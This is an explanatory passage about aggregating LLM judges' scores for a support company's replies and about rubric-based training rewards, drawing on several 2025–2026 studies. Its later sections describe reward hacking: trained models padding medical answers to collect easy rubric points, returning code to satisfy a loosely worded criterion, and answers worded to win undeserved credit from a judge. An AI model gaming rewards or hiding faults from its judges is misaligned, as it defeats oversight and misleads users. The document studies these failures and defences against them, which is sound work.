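A developer can describe the rule in a judge's prompt instead of in code, and ask only for the final score. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) included such a prompt in a large experiment on diabetes treatment. Four open-source models wrote recommendations for 16 invented patients, and the same four models graded them from 0 to 100 on seven questions, such as dosage and side effects.

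The researchers varied the grader, its strictness, the prompt type and the order of the prompt's sections. They ran every combination with and without a rubric written for the particular patient and repeated each one three times, which produced 82,944 rating sessions.

One type of prompt told the grader to act as three internal judges. The first scored whether the recommendation was sufficiently tied to the patient's details (j₁), the second whether the treatment was suitable (j₂), and the third whether it was safe (j₃). The final score was

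- j₃, if j₃ was at or below a threshold τ
- (j₁ + j₂ + j₃) / 3, otherwise.

Baek and colleagues call this a safety veto, but the formula can raise a score as well as lower it. If τ is 30 and the three scores are 10, 10 and 30, the average is 16.7 but the formula returns 30. Taking the smaller of j₃ and the average would prevent the increase.

The table compares the effect of this prompt, in points, with that of other changes. The figures are plain averages calculated from the published mean scores. They cover all four graders, except in rows that compare two of them.

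| Change | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-veto prompt instead of a plain one | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Five-step audit instead of a plain prompt | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Strict instead of lenient instructions | −2.1 | −6.5 |
| GLM-5 instead of Qwen-3.5 as the grader | +4.5 | +10.5 |
| Gemma-4 instead of Qwen-3.5 as the grader | +12.9 | −2.0 |

Adding the rubric had the largest effect, lowering the average score by 7.69 to 49.64 points, depending on the question. But the graders with a rubric also scored each requirement from 0 to 2 instead of giving one score out of 100, so the rubric's content may not explain the whole drop.

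The small effect of the safety-veto prompt does not show that separate judges with a veto would make little difference. One model acted as all three internal judges from the same prompt, so its impression of safety could easily influence the other two scores. The experiment also did not test three internal judges with a plain average, a comparison needed to isolate the effect of the veto.

Average scores are a poor measure of a veto because they hide how often it applied. To assess the veto, the researchers would also need to know which recommendations were unsafe, but they did not compare the graders' scores with clinicians' judgements. If they had recorded j₁, j₂ and j₃ in each session, a program could have applied both the average and the veto to the same three scores, without a separate set of sessions for each rule.

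### A language model as adjudicator

A separate adjudicator receives the judges' reports and issues the final score. The Chairman in *Specialists or Generalists?* had this role, and its prompt contained both a veto and a cap. The specialists had already given numerical scores, so a program could have enforced both rules once someone decided whether the cap should be 2 or 3.

When a rule fully determines the result, an LLM can at best match a program, and it can also depart from the rule, just as a single judge's overall verdict often fails to follow from its own scores for separate qualities. No published study seems to have given the same findings to a program and an LLM adjudicator and compared the results. A company that already uses an LLM adjudicator can easily check it by recalculating past totals from the stored scores and counting how often the adjudicator broke the rule.

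An LLM adjudicator is more useful when the decision requires reading. Wahi gives a model this role in PROCTOR, a system for improving the prompts of AI agents that review contracts and code. One model diagnoses why the agent failed, a second proposes an edit to its prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the edit. The Teacher judges things no simple program can, such as whether a new instruction would work in general or only fits a training example.

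A program makes the final decision. It applies an edit only if

M = 1 and T = 1

where M is 1 if the edit passes all the mechanical checks, and T is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The program then tests the new prompt on the training cases and keeps it only if the pass rate is at least as high as before. The Teacher can therefore block an edit but can never rescue one that failed a mechanical check. The support company could use the same arrangement for its replies, with an LLM reviewer that can stop a reply but cannot release one that a program has stopped.

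Wahi also spent six rounds trying to improve the judge that rated codebases. Rewriting its rubric soon stopped helping, and the only reliable gain came from making the judge produce its output in a set order. The evidence is limited because people had rated only 15 of the 54 codebases. A model tuned to match their ratings had labelled the other 39, so the results mostly show how well the judge agreed with another model. Gao and colleagues also set the order, requiring their judge to give evidence and defects before any scores, but they do not test what difference this makes.

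Wahi proposes, but has not tested, an adversarial judge with four roles (Examiner, Advocate, Challenger and Adjudicator) and caps on its score. The six rounds used a single judge, so they show the limits of rewriting a rubric but not whether more roles would help. Wahi's general argument for mechanical checks would also support enforcing the caps in code, whatever the four roles conclude.

### Discussion and arbitration

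Other systems use extra models to settle disagreements. *CollabEval* (2025) has several judges grade independently, discuss their assessments over several rounds and then reach a final judgement. *DAFE* (2025), a method for grading free-form answers to questions, starts with two judges and calls a third only if they disagree. If the first two disagree on 10% of answers, it averages 2.1 calls per answer instead of three.

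*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) describes a system that uses three models to score each judgement against a rubric and discards judgements that fall below a threshold. A developer could use such a filter to remove poorly reasoned vetoes before they take effect, but it would need to keep the correct ones.

An August 2026 study of debates between LLM judges found that debating biased scores downwards, and that a single judge agreed best with human raters on average. This bias would be particularly harmful if a veto or cap were then applied, because a small drop can push an acceptable score below the threshold.

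These methods are also designed for judges that answer the same question. If two privacy judges disagree about whether an address belongs to a stranger, at least one is wrong, and a third judge may help. Specialists answer different questions, so their scores can differ widely without any disagreement. Asking a privacy judge and a tone judge to reach a consensus could even be harmful, because the privacy judge might raise its score for the reply's friendly tone.

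An adjudicator makes sense when specialist judges disagree about a fact. For example, the accuracy judge might treat an address as a mistyped version of the customer's own, while the privacy judge treats it as another person's. An adjudicator that can see the customer's record could decide whose address it is. It should return only that answer, and the program should calculate the score.

### A formula fitted to preferences

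A designer has to choose the threshold for a veto or the weights for an average. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) replaces these choices with a formula learned from data. Several judges, each with its own rubric, score an answer, and the formula predicts a preference score from their scores.

They try two kinds of formula. The first is a generalised additive model, which has the form

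predicted preference = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, each x is one judge's score, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. The second is a small neural network, which can also learn how the scores interact.

Unlike a fixed weight, a fitted curve can drop steeply when the privacy score falls from 3 to 2 and hardly change between 9 and 10, if people's preferences follow that pattern. It can also correct for a judge that is always two points too strict. However, in the additive model, a high value on one curve can still offset a low value on another. The neural network could learn that good tone makes no difference after a privacy breach, but nobody could confirm that by reading its weights.

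The formula learns whatever preferences the data contain. In this study, language models playing different personas produced the preference labels, so a good fit shows that the formula can reproduce those personas' preferences. Real customers may prefer Reply A because it is accurate and friendly, without realising that it contains a stranger's data. A formula fitted to their preferences would learn to reward such replies.

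Rare faults have little influence on the fit. Suppose the company fits a formula to 1,000 replies that people scored from 0 to 10, and five of the replies disclose a stranger's data. People gave those five a 0, but the formula predicts a 7 for each. Its root-mean-square error is 1.5 points on the other 995 replies and only 1.58 points on all 1,000. The company could conclude from that figure that the formula works well, although it misses every disclosure.

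Learned weights also hide a decision about values. A company that sets a privacy weight of 0.4 can explain and defend that choice, but a fitted weight also depends on which replies were in the data and how closely the judges' scores were correlated. If accuracy and tone scores nearly always rise and fall together, the data cannot show which people care about, and the formula may split the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

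A sensible compromise is to learn only the trade-offs the company is willing to accept. It can fit the formula to replies without serious faults to find out how much customers value completeness compared with tone. A program can then apply the privacy veto, whatever total the formula gives.

### Judgement for the fault, arithmetic for the consequence

A model or a person usually has to judge whether a fault is present, but once the company has fixed its rules, working out the fault's consequences takes only arithmetic. The table shows this division for the support company.

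| Decision | Who or what should make it |
|---|---|
| Does the reply reveal personal data? | The privacy judge |
| Does the quoted address match the customer's record? | A program, or a person if the match is unclear |
| Which disclosures are serious enough for a veto? | The company, in a written definition |
| Does this disclosure meet that definition? | The privacy judge |
| Do two findings describe the same mistake? | An LLM adjudicator or a person |
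| Which caps apply, and what is the total? | A program |
| What happens if a score is missing? | The company in advance, with a program applying the rule |

This division also means that the privacy judge does not need to be told what effect its score will have. A judge told that a low score will reject a good reply might be less likely to give one. Maloo's judge cannot adjust its scores this way because it is given one criterion at a time and never the scoring rule. The privacy prompt should therefore define a 2 without mentioning that it triggers a veto. Whether this makes judges more likely to report serious faults is an open question, but leaving out the mention has no downside.

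Some faults aren't covered by any of the company's rules. A cheerful reply about a dead customer's account, for example, may get good scores from every specialist. An LLM adjudicator that reads the whole reply might notice the problem, but it should report a new finding, with the offending passage, instead of lowering the total as it sees fit. A person can then decide whether the finding should block the reply and whether the company needs a new rule.

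The program should store each finding with its evidence, the rule it triggered and the resulting total. Gao and colleagues keep this kind of record for every cap. If a customer-service manager later asks why a reply got a 3, the company can tell whether the privacy judge misread an address or the cap was too strict. It can correct a misreading by changing the judge's prompt or giving the judge better records, and it can loosen a cap by changing one number in the code and recalculating the old totals.

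## Averages and vetoes as training rewards

The rule for combining judges' scores determines which replies pass an evaluation, and it also influences what a model writes if the developer trains the model on the combined score. Suppose the support company trains its model on the plain average of the four judges' scores, and some replies copy out more of an order record than the customer needs. The extra copying raises accuracy and completeness by two points each and lowers privacy by three. The average rises by 0.25, so training makes such copying more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted.

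### Rubric rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers like those that earned high scores, or rewards. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the software compares them with one another. An answer with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

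A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but not the quality of medical advice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore had a language model write a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the normalised weighted sum

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where each w is a weight and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Meeting one important and one optional criterion thus made up exactly for failing an essential one.

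The researchers compared this formula with a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score generally produced better models. They describe the fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune. In a separate test on health questions, a model trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for one trained on the full rubrics. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which describe serious mistakes to avoid, made no difference. The researchers suspect that a language model can't easily predict which mistakes will matter, which would make it hard to generate veto conditions automatically.

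Papers also differ in how the sum treats faults. In *RAR^2* (2026), a fault has a negative weight and lowers the total. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), avoiding a fault earns points. If the desired qualities have a total weight of 6 and the faults a total weight of 4, an empty answer gets 0 under the first method and 0.4 under the second.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) made early use of a veto in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They took the weighted sum as a baseline and added other options, including a rule that failure on a critical dimension, such as a check for reward hacking, cancels the rewards from all the others. In early training runs, their model had quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a rubric against them for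 later runs. Training then stayed stable for longer, but the new rubric also added criteria, so this improvement is not evidence for the veto alone. *V-Rubrics* (2026) used a similar rule for questions about images, where a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria.

### The same criteria, summed or grouped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether the weighted sum itself encourages reward hacking. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, separately on medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Training ran for 300 steps, with the model writing eight answers to each prompt. The main comparisons used the same prompts, criteria and training method, and changed only how the judge grouped and scored the criteria.

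The researchers scored the medical models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that the HealthBench benchmark provides for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early; in a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

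The answers had also become about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. According to one of them, a long or unclear referral could distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers attribute the problem to compensation, in which reward from easy criteria makes up for failures on hard ones. In a weighted sum, the reward for meeting a criterion depends on its weight, regardless of difficulty. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning, while reminding them to drink water takes almost none. If both have the same weight, a model can raise its reward more easily by adding reminders. To test this without training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured the change in reward, multiplied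 by 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria, same wording | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher after losing its most important advice and mentioning one extra item. The grouped rewards removed most of the gain from the extra item but, like the weighted sum, barely lowered the score for the missing advice. One possible reason is that many groups had already failed, so deleting the advice could not lower their scores further.

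### How grouping changes the reward

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups. Each group carries the combined weight of its criteria and counts only if the answer meets all of them. A language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains.

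Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them changes how much each criterion is worth. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria that an answer meets independently. If the answer has a 90% chance of meeting each of the other three, meeting the fourth adds 0.9³, or about 73%, of the group's weight on average. If those chances are 30%, it adds about 3%. In a weighted sum, it would add 25% in both cases. Completing a nearly finished part of the task therefore earns more reward under grouping than collecting easy points from several parts.

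ProRubric still lets success in one group of criteria make up for failure in another. For a training prompt about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it combined 32 criteria into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising an emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that failed to recognise the emergency but passed everything else would get 174 / 233, or 75%, of the full reward, whereas a real veto would give it no reward.

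The table shows the results for the medical version of Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped criteria, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
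| Judge's overall score for the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while larger weights and shorter answers recovered almost none of it. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, scoring 29.5 on appropriateness after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

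The results support avoiding a sum of separate criteria more strongly than they support vetoes. Partial credit within each group worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did an overall score from a judge that had read the full list. The researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are better. One judge graded the whole rubric in a single call, and its prompt for the grouped versions stated that every criterion in a group had to hold. Because the versions didn't combine the same verdicts, some of the improvement may come from differences in the verdicts rather than in the arithmetic.

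Missing criteria also matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributed a similar decline to rubrics that omitted important failures. When the ProRubric researchers added one criterion requiring answers to stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. The comparison favors the new criterion, which had a large weight and covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, so the criterion and the grouping seem to help in partly different ways.

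None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, raised it to 66.3, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. Each example was the best of six attempts according to a rubric. But fine-tuning harmed performance on other tasks more, lowering Qwen3-8B's score on a set of difficult science questions by 12 points.

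An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured both appropriateness and coverage. Its agreement with physicians on such criteria was 0.62, close to the 0.65 agreement among physicians. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%. The two judges disagreed about ProRubric, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 33% of such pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 80%.

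In the other three subjects, the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better in all three, with changes of −3.7, −0.3 and +24.3. In science, however, grouping the original wording helped only slightly. ProRubric also did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where broad coverage is the goal and many small points can reasonably add up.

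### Rewards that fall to zero

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, applied a stricter rule to a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a score from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, but it falls to zero if

- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- at least two essential criteria score from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

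With three essential criteria, scores of 1, 1 and 0.5 pass, while 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a reward of zero. A response also gets zero reward if it repeats endlessly or mixes languages.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared their method with a reward that checks only the final answer. The average over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The researchers never tested the method with only the gate removed, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the gate.

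The gate is also stricter than it looks, because the software first stretches the scores within each group of answers to make small differences count. If every answer to a prompt passes a criterion's threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5, the highest becomes 1, and the others fall in between. Suppose the answers score between 0.91 and 0.99 on each of two essential criteria for how accurately the model copied some text. An answer that scored 0.98 on both would drop to about 0.94 on both. The published formulas count these as two partly met criteria, so the reward is zero.

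Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, come closest to isolating a veto. They add criteria during training as the model finds loopholes. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the model has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites it or adds an anti-gaming criterion. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric asked only for "a script", and the model returned Python code. The judge added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts. The reward is then

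reward = r × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where r is the share of all criteria met, and each s is 1 if the answer meets an anti-gaming criterion and 0 if it does not. One violation therefore makes the whole reward zero. In an average of ten equally weighted criteria, it would cost only 0.1, and a trick that satisfied two other criteria would still pay off.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with and without this veto. They tested both trained models on Arena-Hard, InfoBench and FollowBench, which also tests whether models follow instructions.

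| Benchmark | Original criteria only | Anti-gaming criteria, averaged | Anti-gaming criteria with veto | Veto without reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, adjusted for style | 1.9 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| InfoBench | 81.2 | 80.8 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction rate | 62.8 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 59.3 |

The model trained with the veto scored higher than the one trained with the average on every benchmark, but only by 1.0 to 4.2 points, and the researchers report no repeat runs for this comparison. The two models were probably also training on different criteria by the end, because the judge wrote new ones in response to each model's answers. The benchmarks measure general quality, not how often each model broke the anti-gaming criteria.

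### Answers that get past the judge

A veto can stop a model from making up for a failure with high scores elsewhere, but it also rewards answers that hide the failure from the judge. Yu and colleagues tested this with 250 answers designed to win undeserved credit. Their trained judge wrongly gave credit on 18.0% of the criteria for these answers, even though it judged 95.0% of the criteria correctly for ordinary answers. During training, a model that finds such a trick will use it more often.

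One answer described the part of a power station that makes steam but never called it a boiler, and an LLM judge gave it full credit. In the researchers' preferred method, a language model copies out the answer's stated conclusion without seeing the correct one, and a program then checks whether they match. Here the model found no conclusion to copy, so the program gave no credit. Across all the deceptive answers, removing the program raised undeserved credit from 18.0% to 21.2%.

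The support company's program could likewise check every address in a reply, instead of only those the privacy judge quotes. A model in training would then have less opportunity to hide a disclosure behind persuasive wording.

### Groups with nothing to learn from

If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. A strict veto makes equal rewards more likely. If each of eight answers independently has a 5% chance of passing, all eight get zero 66% of the time. With a 20% chance of passing, this falls to 17%.

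This problem can be common. In the ProRubric experiments, putting all the criteria in one group gave identical rewards to all eight answers in 63–66% of the sets. The resulting model matched the normal version on appropriateness but had lower coverage (33.5 instead of 35.0). KWBench's mandatory criteria would cause the same problem if used as a training reward, because no model met all of them on almost half of the tasks.

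A fixed penalty avoids some of this, because it preserves the differences between failing answers. But the model could then learn to write more polished replies that still disclose a stranger's data. For a serious fault, it may be better for the model to learn nothing from a set of answers that all fail, provided it passes often enough on other prompts. The company could start with prompts on which the model sometimes passes. No published experiment seems to have compared a veto, a cap and a fixed penalty as training rewards.

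### False vetoes during training

A false veto trains the model to avoid a good answer. Suppose eight answers deserve rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge wrongly reports a serious fault in the best one. In an average of ten criteria, the error would lower that answer's reward by 0.1, leaving it with an advantage of about +1.1. A veto would lower its reward to zero and its advantage to about −2.4, so training would make such answers less likely.

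The mistaken zero also lowers the group's mean from 0.69 to 0.59, which raises the advantage of answers that deserve 0.6 from about −0.8 to slightly above zero. Training now weakly encourages these answers, although they are among the worst in the group.

A judge's consistent errors do more lasting harm than its random ones, which may partly cancel over many prompts. If the privacy judge always mistakes a customer's second address for a stranger's, the model could learn never to mention second addresses, even when the customer asks about one.

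The last column of the CARE table shows the effect of unreliable vetoes. Without the reference answers, the judge had to detect reward hacking from its own knowledge. Two stronger models both agreed with 65.3% of its decisions, compared with 95.2% when it had the references. In a smaller check by people, agreement was 67.1% without the references and 99.1% with them. The model trained with the less reliable vetoes did worse on InfoBench and FollowBench than the model trained with no anti-gaming criteria, but better on Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies the effect of a badly written constraint.

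A developer can look for such errors before training by having the judge grade the same answers several times. *RAR^2* similarly separates stable differences between answers from noise in repeated judgements of one answer. Repeated grading doesn't reveal errors the judge makes every time, so finding those still requires human labels.

### What carries over to evaluation

The large fall in appropriateness came from training. A stored reply can't change in response to the rule that scores it, so a company that grades each reply once should not expect the same damage from a weighted sum. The test with edited medical answers is more relevant to such a company because it involved no training. With the same rubric, a weighted sum will raise an answer's score for mentioning an extra item and barely lower it for losing the main advice.

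Evaluation can also favour replies that exploit weaknesses in the scoring rule, even though the model's weights don't change. For example, a company might generate 20 drafts and send the one with the highest average, or rewrite its prompt until the average rises. The effect is probably weaker than that of hundreds of training steps. A similar risk arises when a company compares outside models that were trained on similar rubrics. In the medical experiment, the trained model beat the untrained one on coverage but lost badly on appropriateness, so such a comparison should include some criteria that the developers could not train on.

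A false veto can also be harder to correct when it is used in training. A company that only evaluates replies can correct the veto by reviewing the reply. After training, the veto may have changed how the model answers many other customers, and the developer may have to correct the judge and train the model again.

The training experiments did not test specialist judges. ProRubric and its weighted-sum baseline both used one judge that graded the whole rubric in a single call, and CARE's comparison changed how the anti-gaming criteria were treated without dividing the grading among judges. The results are a reason for caution about summing many small criteria, and they give some support to a veto on well-checked constraints. It is still unknown whether four specialists with a privacy veto would train a better support model than the average of the same four scores.
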